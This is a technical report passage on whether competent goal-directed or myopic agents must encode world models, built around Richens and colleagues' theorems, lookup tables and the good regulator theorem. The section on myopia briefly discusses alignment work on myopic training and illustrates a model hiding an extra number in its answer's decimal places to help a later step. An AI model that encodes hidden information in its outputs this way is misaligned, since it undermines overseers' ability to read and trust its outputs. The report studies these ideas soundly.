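Even one step ahead, prediction therefore requires much more knowledge than choice. A transition function is a list of one-step predictions, so an agent that reports them accurately has the complete function. An agent that only chooses among actions may know just how they rank.

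### Sub-goals, steps and attempts

What matters is the depth of a goal, meaning its number of sub-goals, rather than how far ahead the agent looks. A goal can have several sub-goals within one step or a single one that takes a thousand steps. The following goals all involve the probability of 0.8 that action a leads from s1 to s3.

| Goal | Depth | Steps needed | What optimal choices show about the 0.8 |
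|---|---|---|---|
| Be in Y next, for every set Y | 1 | one | no limit |
| Be in s3 eventually | 1 | any number | no limit |
| Take a now and land in s3, or take b now and miss s3 | 2 | one | at least 0.5, given the choices in the first row |
| Bet on whether one attempt at a in s1 will reach s3 | 3 | any number | at least 0.5 |

Theorem 2 covers only the first row. "Eventually" goals also have depth 1, but an agent that is good at them may have to find its way across the whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives an example with five states in a line, where left and right moves sometimes fail. One policy heads straight for the middle state. Another sometimes moves outwards, because the end states have direct links back to the middle. Both reach the middle eventually with probability 1, however often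 moves fail.

The same is true in every environment of the kind Richens and colleagues study, since each state is reachable from every other. The best achievable chance of eventually reaching any given state is always 1, and an agent only has to avoid getting stuck. In the three-state process, it must not stay in s2 forever by repeating b. Mixing removes even this requirement if q gives every state a positive probability, because each step then has some minimum chance of landing in s3 whatever the agent does, so every policy eventually reaches s3. The policy is again compatible with any value strictly between 0 and 1.

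The third goal looks no further ahead than the first, but it mentions the agent's own action. Taking a succeeds with probability 0.8 and taking b with probability 0.6, so the agent takes a. This choice implies that the probabilities of reaching s3 under the two actions add up to at least 1. The agent's choice for "be in s3 next" already showed that a's probability is the larger of the two, so it must be at least ½. In the mixed environment the agent would choose b instead, because b would succeed with probability 0.915 and a with only 0.125. An agent that looks one step ahead can therefore reveal numerical information if its goals specify actions as well as next states.

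The last goal comes from Nayebi, who remarks that accurate modelling is not required when n = 1 and calls that case purely myopic. Here, however, n has a different meaning and counts attempts at a transition. The agent's first action commits it to either "at most k successes" or "more than k successes". It must then travel to the chosen state, take the chosen action n times in all and see how often the chosen outcome follows. Richens and colleagues assign a goal with n attempts a depth of 2n + 1, so even one attempt has depth 3, and the trip to the chosen state may be long.

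An agent that is optimal at this goal differs from the agent of Theorem 2. For a in s1 it bets on success, because 0.8 is more than ½, while in the mixed environment it would bet on failure. An observer who sees the bet on success and guesses that its probability is 0.75 is wrong by at most 0.25. Nayebi is right that this falls well short of an accurate model, but the bound is more than trivial. The agent compares the chances of an outcome and its opposite under the same action, and since those chances add up to 1, this amounts to comparing the chance of success with ½.

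### A short horizon does not make the step easy

Theorem 2 limits what an observer can infer from a myopic agent's choices, but it leaves open how much the agent must know to choose well. Whoever describes the environment decides how long a step lasts. If a step lasts a year and the actions are two cancer treatments, "be alive next" is a one-step goal. Choosing well may then take a great deal of medical knowledge, even though the choice shows an observer only which treatment is better.

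Predicting text is a clearer case, because language models train on one step at a time. Suppose that a program learns to predict the next word in records of a planner's instructions and actions. To predict the next action after an instruction to visit s2, then s3, then s2 again, the program must work out what the planner would do. If its top prediction is always right, carrying out that prediction at each step produces an agent with the planner's policy. An observer could recover anything from this agent's choices that they could recover from the planner's. Theorem 2 doesn't apply to this agent, even though the program was trained only to predict the next word.

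AI alignment researchers have discussed this distinction for years under the name myopia. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger (2021) call an agent time-limited myopic if it gives no weight to later rewards, which corresponds to γ = 0 in the equations for Q-values. Their standard example is an agent that imitates a human one action at a time. Such an agent attracted interest as a possible safety measure because it would never imitate badly now to make later imitation easier. Xu and Hubinger also hold that myopic training does not guarantee myopic thinking.

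A myopic imitator of a far-sighted person has to represent the far-sightedness somewhere. *How complex are myopic imitators?* (2022) sketches how this might look inside an idealised program. The program has a general model of the world, which includes a function that returns a given person's response to a given situation. To imitate the person, it calls that function and outputs the result. Inside the function, a simulated human weighs consequences years away. The post still classes the program as myopic, because its definition covers only how the program selects among candidates for its own output. It concedes that the line blurs if a real network doesn't separate this selection from the simulated human's.

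Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the same point as an objection in a comment on Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021). He argued that anyone who wants a myopic system to design a complicated machine wants a design whose parts work together over time. It then matters little that the system's components are myopic, just as it matters little that transistors contain no models of the future. This argument is persuasive about what the system must be able to work out, but it doesn't show that the system would steer events towards distant outcomes of its own choosing.

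Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, explains why training might keep the two apart. A predictor's training scores each answer separately. If a slightly wrong answer to one question made the next question much easier, training would penalise whatever produced the wrong answer and reward whatever exploited the easier question, but it would not give the wrong answer special credit for making that question easier. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, explicitly credits actions for later rewards. Demski offers this as a rough intuition, and several commenters doubted that it would hold for a system that had developed aims of its own.

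*How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) distinguishes three kinds of myopia. A system may fail to think about the future, care only about its next prediction, or ignore the effects of its own outputs. Training on human text produces only the third kind, according to the post. Training rewards thinking ahead, because a system can predict the next move in a chess game more easily if it works out how the opponent will reply. It also rewards computation that helps predict later words, because a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, can reuse earlier internal results in later predictions. But the training text already exists, so the model gains nothing by trying to make it more predictable.

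In a comment on the post, Oesterheld illustrates the difference with a model that must output the x-th Fibonacci number and then the next one. If the second part of the model is too weak to compute its number alone, the first part could help by encoding an extra number in the decimal places of its answer. Training wouldn't encourage this, because the second part is given the true first answer during training, and the extra digits would only make the first part's answer less accurate. But training may well shape an internal result that both parts share in a way that makes the first number somewhat less accurate in order to improve the second.

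Next-word prediction can even determine the complete rules of a simple world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) consider worlds with finitely many states, where each state allows certain symbols to come next. A game with a fixed set of legal moves is one example. They prove that if a model gives positive probability to exactly the allowed symbols after *every* valid sequence, it generates exactly the valid sequences of that world. This is because a sequence is valid if each symbol in it was allowed when it came. To recover the rules in this sense, the model only has to distinguish allowed symbols from forbidden ones, and its probabilities can otherwise be wrong.

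The argument depends heavily on the words "after every valid sequence". A real model only has to do well on average over the sequences it tends to meet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested what sequence models carried over to new tasks. Many models that predicted the next symbol very well showed little tendency to generalise according to the true state of the world. They may have relied on coarser descriptions that lump together states a full model would distinguish. So a hard one-step task can require rich knowledge, but a high score on it doesn't prove that the model learned the world's actual structure.

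Experiments on language models show that some computation for later words happens early. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much of the computation before a word bears on the words after it. On path-finding problems, even models trained only to predict the next word prepared for later positions when the task required it. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues studied rhyming verse. They could change the rhyme at the end of a line by adding a vector to the model's activations at the end of the line before, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed to fit. They found this in models with as few as a billion parameters, and call the mechanism universal.

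Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could also read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, in three families of models. But when they replaced those activations, they found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, depended on them. The others kept using the earlier rhyme word as they wrote the new line. The two results are compatible, since a model may respond to a signal that researchers insert at the line break without normally relying on one there. A model often needs no stored plan to finish a couplet, because it can use the earlier rhyme word directly.

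## When competence does determine a predictive model

When an agent bets well on a single attempt at a transition, an observer learns only whether the transition's probability is above or below ½. A bet on the number of successes in many attempts reveals much more, because the expected number depends on the probability. Richens and colleagues use such bets in Theorem 1 to prove that a sufficiently competent agent's policy determines the transition function to within a stated error.

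### Where the agent changes its bet

In the three-state process, action a leads from s1 to s3 with probability 0.8. An observer who doesn't know this number can give the agent an either-or goal:

- take a now, and then succeed at most k times in n attempts, or
- take b now, and then succeed more than k times in n attempts.

As before, the first action only commits the agent to one of the two alternatives. Each attempt consists of taking a in s1 and succeeds if the next state is s3.

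The agent can always return to s1 between attempts, but it can't influence their outcomes, which are like tosses of a biased coin. The number of successes X therefore has a binomial distribution, and the agent's best chances of achieving the two alternatives are P(X ≤ k) and P(X > k). For ten attempts, the values near the switch are as follows.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better first action |
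|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | b |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | b |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | a |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | a |

The agent should take b for every k up to 7 and a for every k from 8 up. The switch comes at the median of X, which is never more than one away from the average number of successes. The observer goes through the goals in order and notes k\*, the first k at which the agent takes a. The estimate is k\*/n, where n is the number of attempts, which here gives 8/10.

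An optimal agent would switch at 8 for any probability between about 0.74 and 0.84. With 100 attempts the switch comes at 80, which narrows the range to between about 0.794 and 0.804. In the mixed environment of the previous section, where one-step goals gave an observer no sign that anything had changed, the probability was 0.125, so the agent would switch at 1 instead of 8. The fraction k/n plays the same role as the stated winning chance of a lottery ticket.

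Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function.

### How far off the estimate can be

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. If its failure rate is at most δ, it can choose "at most k" only when

P(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ) P(X > k), which is the same as P(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

This holds at k\*. One step earlier the agent chose "more than k\* − 1", so P(X ≥ k\*) must be at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) as well. The switch therefore can't lie far out in either tail of the distribution. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the chance that X lands t or more standard deviations to one side of its average is at most 1/(1 + t²). Putting the two together gives t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). Since the standard deviation of X is √(nP(1 − P)), dividing by n gives

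|P̂ − P| ≤ √( P(1 − P) / (n(1 − δ)) ).

Each attempt contains two sub-goals (take a in s1, then land in s3 or miss it), and the opening action adds one more, so n attempts give a goal depth of 2n + 1. For the probability of 0.8, the bound and the estimates an agent could produce are as follows.

| Attempts | Goal depth | δ | Bound on the error | Possible estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0 | 0.126 | 0.8 |
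| 10 | 21 | 0.5 | 0.179 | 0.8 or 0.9 |
| 100 | 201 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.5 | 0.057 | 0.78 to 0.82 |

The bound is loose here. For small δ and many attempts, Richens and colleagues show that the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.99 has to know the probability fairly well if the goals are deep enough. With 10,000 attempts, the bound is again 0.04. The count of successes is then almost never far from 80% of the attempts, so an agent that bets on the wrong side of a distant threshold almost never wins, and even a failure rate of 0.99 doesn't allow that.

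An agent's choices reveal little about the probabilities of rare transitions. Suppose a transition happens once in a thousand attempts. Over 100 attempts, betting on "no successes" wins about 90% of the time, and an agent that believed the transition was impossible would make the same bet. Every probability below about 0.7% leads to the same choices. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with a finite goal depth need not learn such transitions.

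The procedure also relies on the agent being right. An agent that believes the probability is 0.6 switches at 6, and an observer who trusts it will infer 0.6. The bound on the failure rate rules out this error. At k = 6, the agent bets on an alternative that wins 12% of the time while the other wins 88%, so its failure rate is about 0.86. Richens and colleagues point out that if one assumes only that the agent acts consistently with its own model, the procedure returns that model, whether or not it is accurate.

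### Recovering models that were already there

Richens and colleagues tried the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. They trained ten agents at each of eleven levels of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. They then gave the agents a simpler kind of goal, a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the probability of success is again 0.8, the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.107, of one failure 0.2, and of two failures in a row 0.04. A good agent therefore prefers one failure to ten successes, but ten successes to two failures. These two choices place the probability of success between about 0.755 and 0.835.

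The mean error fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents and the shallowest goals to 0.031 for the most experienced agents and deep goals. Most of the improvement came from experience. Agents with 500 steps still had a mean error of 0.155 at the greatest depth tested, because deeper goals can't reveal what an agent hasn't learned. The recovery itself probably added little error. If 10,000 steps are spread evenly over the 100 state-action pairs, each pair gets about 100 trials, and a probability of 0.2 estimated directly from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03.

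The agents also violated the theorem's main premise, because they failed completely at some goals at every level of experience and every depth. The guarantee therefore did not apply, yet the mean error still shrank with depth at about the rate expected from the theorem. The premise is apparently stricter than it needs to be.

However, these agents were model-based. Each one had estimated the transition function from its experience and used that estimate to plan. When it had to choose between a run of n successes and a run of m failures, it compared Pⁿ with (1 − P)ᵐ, using its own estimate of P. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from the behaviour of an agent that has one, but not that a model emerges in an agent trained by a model-free method.

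### Fewer goals and less reliable agents

As stated, Theorem 1 assumes competence at every goal up to some depth, and Cifuentes notes that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. The proof uses far fewer, only one for each transition and each value of k, or about 200,000 in the experiment's environment with 100 attempts. The goals used in the proof can be long. "At most 8 successes in 10 attempts" is a list of 1,013 acceptable sequences when written out in full, but Cifuentes also proves that goals with only two sequences, such as the runs used in the experiment, are enough to recover each probability with an error that shrinks roughly as log n/n.

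The simpler goals make competence harder to check. An optimal agent wins the original either-or bet at least half the time, so an observer can check an agent's competence by letting it play. But 100 successes in a row, with probability 0.8 each, happen about twice in ten billion tries, so nobody could verify by watching that an agent achieves most of that success rate.

An agent's competence is also unlikely to be the same across goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that respond only to the current state and the goal. It proves that if such an agent is deterministic and less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1, it does worse than that rate on some deep enough goal. Small flaws compound when a goal repeats the same sub-goal. An agent with 90% of the best possible chance of achieving a sub-goal once has less than 1% of the best possible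 chance of achieving it 44 times in a row. Theorem 1 allows arbitrary accuracy for agents that stay within a fixed δ below 1 at every depth, but no imperfect agent of this kind can meet that condition.

Lu and colleagues respond by certifying one transition at a time. They use goals about *exactly* r or exactly r + 1 successes and require a low failure rate only on the goals for that transition. With no failures and 100 attempts, their bound for the probability of 0.8 is about 0.005, compared with 0.04 from Theorem 1. With a failure rate of 0.1, their bound never falls below 0.02, whereas the bound in Theorem 1 keeps shrinking as the goals get deeper. Their algorithm also needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide whether to certify a transition, so it suits auditing an agent in a known environment better than learning about an unknown one.

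A maze of 625 cells illustrates the idea. When a key and a door were at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When a pen and paper were at transitions that had failed certification, the agent often got stuck in loops. These agents, too, planned with models they had estimated from random walks.

Nayebi replaces the bound on each goal with a bound on the average failure rate over all the test goals, and allows agents that choose at random. The key step relates failure to mistakes. If an agent makes the wrong bet with probability w, and the right bet wins with probability ½ + m, then

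δ = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

At k = 7 in the table of ten attempts, the right bet wins with probability 0.68. An agent that gets this bet wrong a fifth of the time has a failure rate of about 0.1. A low average failure rate therefore means few mistakes on any bet that isn't close to a coin toss, and the agent's choices across all values of k together give an estimate of the probability. But the guarantee also holds only on average. An average error of 0.01 over 2,000 transitions could mean that the estimates for 20 of them are completely wrong.

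Cifuentes keeps the bound on each goal and also allows random choices, but requires δ below ½. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose its first action wins the either-or bet half the time, whatever the probabilities are. That is at least half of the best achievable chance, so the agent keeps its failure rate at or below ½ without knowing the probabilities. The rows for δ = 0.5 in the earlier table therefore depend on the agent being deterministic. For agents that may choose at random, Cifuentes's bound at 100 attempts is about 0.06 with no failures and 0.1 with δ = 0.4.

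### Hidden states

Richens and colleagues left open what happens when the agent sees only part of the environment's state. Cifuentes shows that the result still holds if the goals refer to the true states, even when every state looks the same to the agent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because after its first action the agent can do as well as possible by acting at random. It will eventually take action a in state s1 the required number of times, and it doesn't need to know when it has done so. If the goals referred only to what the agent can see, and every state looked the same, the agent would need no knowledge of the transitions.

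Nayebi avoids this problem by letting agents bet on their own future observations, typically on whether a particular observation will follow a given sequence of actions. One version of the result concerns memory. Suppose that two histories end in the same observation, but an event has probability 0.8 after one and 0.2 after the other. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories must bet the same way after both, so it wins half of its bets on average when it could have won 80%, a failure rate of 0.375 relative to the best possible. It can achieve a lower rate only if its memory differs between the two histories. Unlike Theorem 1, this result establishes something about the inside of the agent, but it covers only distinctions that the bets test.

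We can't infer how likely events are from an agent's bets at even odds, even if every bet is correct. Nayebi constructs pairs of environments in which every such bet has the same right answer but the probabilities differ. We can estimate the probabilities by adding lottery tickets like those in the previous section. If the agent compares each event with K tickets whose chances of winning are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared error of the estimate is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the average failure rate. With ten tickets and no failures, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05.

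Theorem 1 depends on repeated attempts from the same state, but in a POMDP (a controlled process whose states are partly hidden), an agent may be unable to tell when it is back in that state. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav (2026) instead assume that the environment resets at the end of each episode, so that one can recreate a history and test the agent after it again. They prove that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a predictive model of its observations. Accepting situations close to the intended one, instead of recreating it exactly, adds only a small error and exponentially reduces the number of samples needed.

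### Unstated goals and changed environments

In all of these results, the agent receives its goal explicitly, and the observer recovers the model by varying that goal. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) instead considers agents that receive no explicit goal. They see only their own trajectories and must infer from them which situation they are in. Any information about the world must then be stored in the agent's memory, so the theorem has to describe how histories map to memories rather than how goals map to actions.

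Another approach keeps the task fixed and changes the environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study agents that adapt to interventions, meaning outside changes to how some variable gets its value. *Math for AI safety* (2026) introduces their method with an agent that chooses between two treatments. Suppose one treatment works only if the patient has an infection, the other works only if the patient doesn't, and the probability of infection is 0.8. An intervention then cures any infection before treatment with probability q, which the agent knows. The probability of infection becomes 0.8(1 − q), which falls below ½ when q passes 0.375, so a good agent switches treatments at that point. An observer who sees the switch at q = 0.375 can solve (1 − q)P = ½ for the original probability of infection, P, and get 0.8.

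Other interventions reveal what causes what. If fever and infection normally occur together, but forcing the fever down doesn't change how the agent treats the infection, then the fever does not cause the infection. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision tasks of this type, optimal choices under all mixtures of such interventions determine the causal structure and the probabilities of everything that affects the outcome. When agents are slightly suboptimal, the error in the inferred probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may go undetected.

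The result covers only decisions, such as classifying an image, that do not affect the environment on which their payoff depends. It therefore excludes ordinary Markov decision processes, where actions change the state, including the three-state process. Within its scope, the agent must know more than Theorem 1 requires. If a state has two components that vary together at each moment, the transition function usually doesn't show which of them influences the other. An agent can plan for any goal without knowing this, but it can't adapt when someone intervenes on one of the components. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

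### What a Q-function, a table and a myopic agent lack

Theorem 1 has five premises that matter for the agents in this report. The agent must be competent at many goals, some of those goals must be deep, its failure rate must stay bounded on each of them, it must see the full state, and it must receive each goal in a form the observer also knows. Three such agents are one that acts on the Q-function for a single reward, one that acts on a table for a single task, and a myopic one that is optimal at every one-step goal.

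| Premise | Q-function for one reward | Table for one task | Myopic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many goals | fails | fails | meets, for one-step goals |
| Depth | fails | fails | fails |
| Bounded failure | fails beyond its own task | fails beyond its own task | fails beyond one step |
| Full observation | meets | meets | meets |
| Known goals | fails | fails | meets |

The Q-function and the table fail mainly because they take no goal as input. In s1, an agent that uses either of them takes action a whatever the observer asks for. With ten attempts, that is the right bet for k = 8 and above. But at k = 0 it is a bet on ten failures in a row, which happen about once in ten million tries. The other bet is almost certain to win, so the agent's failure rate is practically 1. A Q-function may look far ahead, but only for its own reward, which does not make the agent able to pursue a sequence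 of sub-goals.

If a Q-function took every goal of the required depth as an input and led to good choices for all of them, it would meet every premise of Theorem 1, and so would a table with enough entries. The theorem would then apply to both, whether or not they *use* the information that an observer can extract from them.

The myopic agent comes closest because it accepts instructions and carries them out perfectly. It lacks only depth, and offering it choices between bets and lottery tickets would make up for that even within a single step.

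### Are the goals questions about probabilities in disguise?

Harwood and colleagues remark that the class of goals behind Theorem 1 "feels unnatural", and that success at these goals is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. The question "Will you succeed at most 8 times in 10, or more often?" is very nearly the question "Is the probability above or below 0.8?" This suggests a serious objection. If the goals are effectively questions about the probabilities, the theorem may show only that an agent must have information about the probabilities to answer enough of these questions correctly.

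The proofs support the objection. The observer uses only the agent's first action. Cifuentes concedes that the goals depend on the world only through the probability P(s′|s,a), and that beyond this the agent needs only the arithmetic to tell which alternative is likelier. Because the goals have no deadline, an agent that had a list of probabilities but otherwise acted at random would pass every test without showing any skill at getting anywhere quickly. Cifuentes suspects that the result for hidden states may not hold if slow success counts for less than fast success.

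Richens and colleagues reply, in effect, that the theorem needs only a small set of simple goals, that there are probably many such sets, and that any agent that can handle all goals of a given depth can handle these. The last point is right, and it means that nobody has to pose the questions for the conclusion to hold. But a small set of goals can still consist entirely of disguised questions. A set of *ordinary* tasks with the same effect would answer the objection, but they leave finding sets of simple tasks that imply a model in general to future work.

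The theorem still has content despite this objection. Whether a bet succeeds depends on the world, so an agent can't pass just by being consistent or by telling the observer what they expect to hear. It is also not obvious in advance how much accuracy a given depth and failure rate imply. But the objection weakens the inference from everyday versatility to a complete model, because an agent may be good at many everyday tasks without being good at these bets, and the theorem doesn't apply to such an agent.

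Everyday tasks contain similar comparisons, as with the maintenance robot from the start of this report. Suppose a repair takes three steps, each of which works with probability 0.8, so the whole repair succeeds with probability 0.512. If the robot has to choose between attempting the repair and looking for an engineer on many days, with a different known chance of finding one each day, an observer can infer from its choices that the repair succeeds about half the time, just as the insurer's choices revealed the risk of a claim. But the observer can't infer how likely each step is to work, because the robot would make the same choices if the steps had probabilities of 0.64, 0.8 and 1, which also give 0.512. Telling these cases apart requires goals that single out one step, and the theorem's goals seem unnatural because they involve repeated attempts at a single step.

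## Tables that cover every goal, and what limited memory changes

The hardest case for any definition of a model is a lookup table that lists the best action for every combination of history and goal. An agent that acts on this table meets all the premises of Theorem 1, because Richens and colleagues define an agent as a mapping from histories and goals to actions and set no conditions on how it works. An observer could therefore compute the transition function from the table as accurately as they liked, even though the agent only looks up actions.

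Nobody could build this table. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 state-action pairs. A sub-goal can accept any set of these pairs, so there are about 10³⁰ sub-goals and more than 10⁶⁰ sequences of two sub-goals. A goal may offer a choice among any number of these sequences. There are also 2 × 10²¹ possible histories after ten steps. The table still matters because a theorem whose only assumption is competence applies to anything competent, and smaller tables that do fit in a computer pose the same problem.

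### Is the model in the table or in the reader?

In the three-state process, action a leads from s1 to s3 with probability 0.8. With ten attempts at this transition, there are eleven bets, one for each threshold k from 0 to 10. The table's entries are b for the first eight bets and a for the last three. At this depth, the table records the 0.8 only through these eleven entries.

There is a good case that they amount to knowledge of the probability. If the probability had been 0.6, the switch from b to a would have come at 6 instead of 8. The observer has only the table to go on, so whatever they get right must come from it. The table can contain this information even if it has to be decoded, just as a compressed file can contain a photograph without listing its pixels.

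The case against counting the table as a world model starts with the knowledge that the observer has to supply. To put the eleven goals in order, find where the answer changes and divide by ten, the observer must know, for example, that the goals belong together and concern repeated attempts at the same thing. The table lists them only as eleven unrelated rows. Someone could work out the rhythm of the moon's orbit from a year of printed tide tables, but few people would say that the tables contain a model of the moon. Nothing in the agent ever unpacks the table, either, whereas a computer unpacks a compressed photograph to show it.

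Suppose that a's chance of reaching s3 drops to 0.2. Changing two numbers corrects a planner's stored transition function. In the lookup table, six of the eleven entries are now wrong, or 60 of 101 if there are 100 attempts, and so are entries for other goals whose best route runs through s1. Correcting one entry doesn't change the others, because no part of the table represents a's chance of reaching s3. By the standards set out earlier, the table's model is recoverable but neither represented nor used.

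Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They write that their theorem proves a world model is "encoded in the agent's policy, not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". In their conclusion they go further and say that the activations of any sufficiently capable and general agent must encode a world model, because the policy is a function of the activations. This is true of the table only in a weak sense, because a single lookup activates one row, which contains one action. To learn a probability, someone would have to record the lookups for many goals, and that record would contain nothing more than the policy itself.

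### Block's machine and Garrabrant's question

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a similar machine, which holds conversations by looking up its replies in a stored list of sensible conversations. It answers as an intelligent person would, but Block held that it has no intelligence of its own, and that any intelligence in its answers belongs to the people who wrote the list. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism. On this view, two systems could respond alike to every possible input even though only one of them behaves intelligently.

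*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows it isn't intelligent, so its processing is irrelevant. Even if that reply works for conversation, it doesn't help with the all-goals table, because the table and a perfect planner choose the same action for every history and every goal. Any difference between them must be internal, so someone who thinks that only the planner has a model has to accept Block's view, at least about models. This is compatible with Theorem 1, which is about the information in a policy and not the processing behind it.

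One objection is that someone or something had to fill in the table. Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, a question that *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* takes up. A giant lookup table could behave like an agent without having an agent's architecture, but perhaps the only way to get such a table is for something agent-like to search for it. Garrabrant's longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the architecture to be in the program, in its causal history or in the process that brought the program to someone's attention. The last option covers the case where a program prints every possible table, which takes no knowledge of the world, and something must then use such knowledge to pick out the right one.

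No one has turned this into a theorem yet, as far as the published work shows. The project behind *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* was too short to find and prove one. Such a theorem would depend heavily on how broadly "agent-like architecture" is defined. Garrabrant wanted the definition to cover evolution, so that a wasp's fixed routine would count as the product of a search. But a broader definition makes it less informative to learn that an agent-like architecture was involved.

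Information about the world must get into the table somehow, but the retort doesn't show that this requires a model. Someone could fill in each row by trial and error, playing both opening moves many times and keeping the one that wins more often, without estimating any transition probabilities. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 79, the better opening wins 56% of the time, so a few hundred rounds with each would usually be enough to identify it.

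This approach is very wasteful, though, because every round contains 100 attempts at the same transition, and a learner that counted the successes could fill in nearly all 101 rows after a few rounds. This suggests that the best argument for a model inside the agent comes from limits on data, time and memory, not from competence alone.

### How large the table has to be

The proof of Theorem 1 uses only a tiny part of the full list of goals. With 20 states, 5 actions and 100 attempts, it uses 202,000 goals (101 thresholds for each of 2,000 transitions). After its opening move, the agent only has to find its way to the state in question, which takes 400 table entries. Almost all of the table therefore consists of opening moves, and the table is much larger than the transition function, which has 1,900 free parameters.

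*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* turns this contrast into a test. A program that computes a function has a fixed length, however many inputs people try, while a lookup table grows with every input it has to cover. The post derives the shortest possible encoding of a table that stores each input and output as a separate entry. If there are T entries in all, the minimum length is

T × H bits,

where H is the entropy of an entry picked at random from the table. For the 202,000 opening moves this comes to about 4 million bits. If an agent's whole program is shorter than that and it still makes every opening move correctly, it is not a table of this kind. It might still be computing something other than what the observer supposes, as the post acknowledges.

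Several readers objected that programs do not divide neatly into lookup tables and everything else. A program might simplify its input before looking up the result. It might also store no inputs, for instance by keeping the answers in a fixed order. Storing an opening move then takes one bit, and the table shrinks to 202,000 bits. The author replied that a program that simplifies its input correctly has already captured something about the function. This seems right, and the opening moves are a good example.

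The 101 entries for each transition are always a run of b's followed by a run of a's, so it is enough to store the point where they switch. That takes about 6.7 bits per transition and reduces the table to about 13,300 bits. But the switch point divided by 100 is exactly the observer's estimate of the transition probability. Compressing the table this way therefore carries out the recovery procedure, and the compressed table is a transition function rounded to about the nearest hundredth.

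| What the agent stores (20 states, 5 actions) | Bits |
|---|---|
| Best policy for one reward | 46 |
| Switch points for 100 attempts | 13,300 |
| Transition function, 8 bits per number | 15,200 |
| Every opening move, in a fixed order | 202,000 |
| Every opening move, listed with its goal | about 4,000,000 |

Further compression has a limit. There are about 2 to the power of 6,650 environments in which every transition probability is a positive whole number of hundredths, and no two of them have the same switch points. An agent that can bet perfectly in whichever of these environments it learns about must therefore store at least 6,650 bits that depend on the environment.

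A tight memory limit thus removes the redundancy and leaves little besides the information in the transition function. The format can still vary. The agent could store its switch points in scrambled form, for example, but it would then have to unscramble each one itself when it needed it. When the agent had the full table, only the observer had to do any work to get a probability from the entries. An agent with too little memory for the table must compute a great many different answers from a few stored numbers, which is much closer to what people usually mean by having a model.

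### Remembering before the task is known

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth uses a memory limit to strengthen the good regulator theorem into a result about the inside of an agent. In his version, events happen in a fixed order:

1. The agent receives some data X about an unknown state of affairs S.
2. It keeps a summary M of the data and loses the rest.
3. A second piece of data, Y, arrives and settles which "game" the agent is playing.
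4. The agent chooses its response using only M and Y.

The agent's response, S and Y together determine how well the agent does. Wentworth assumes that the agent's choices maximise expected utility and that M contains no more information than this requires.

The three-state process can illustrate the theorem. Suppose the effects of a and b in s1 are either as usual or swapped, and the agent considers both equally likely. It sees the results of taking a in s1 three times. A success (landing in s3) is twice as likely with the usual effects as with the swapped ones, and a failure is three times as likely with the swapped effects as with the usual ones. After h successes and f failures, the odds that the effects are as usual are therefore 2ʰ to 3ᶠ.

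| Successes | Possible orders | Chance that effects are as usual | Best action for "be in s3 next" | Tickets the agent should turn down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.89 | a | 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.57 | a | 0.1 and 0.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.18 | b | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.04 | b | none |

If the only possible game is to reach s3 at the next step, the agent needs to remember only whether there were at least two successes, which takes one bit. Now suppose Y also includes games in which the agent either bets that the effects are as usual or takes a lottery ticket with a stated chance of winning. If the possible chances are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, each of the four rows requires different behaviour. The agent doesn't know in advance which ticket it will see, so its summary must distinguish all four rows.

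The general proof has two cases. If two sets of data imply the same probabilities for S, the best response is the same in every game, so a summary that distinguished them would waste memory. In the example, the agent should forget the order of the successes. If two sets of data imply different probabilities, a rich enough collection of games includes at least one in which the best responses differ, and an agent whose summary didn't distinguish them would respond wrongly to one of them. M therefore distinguishes two sets of data exactly when they imply different probabilities for S, which is why Wentworth calls M a model.

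This conclusion is stronger than the original theorem's because it is about what the agent stores. It is less clear how much of a model M amounts to. M could consist of the labels 1 to 4, or of four colours, and nobody could tell from a label alone that it stands for 0.89. One reader of the post pointed out that many different systems lead to the same optimal M, so M alone does not determine how the system works. The probabilities can be reconstructed only from M together with the agent's choices in each game, so it is more accurate to say that the whole agent encodes them.

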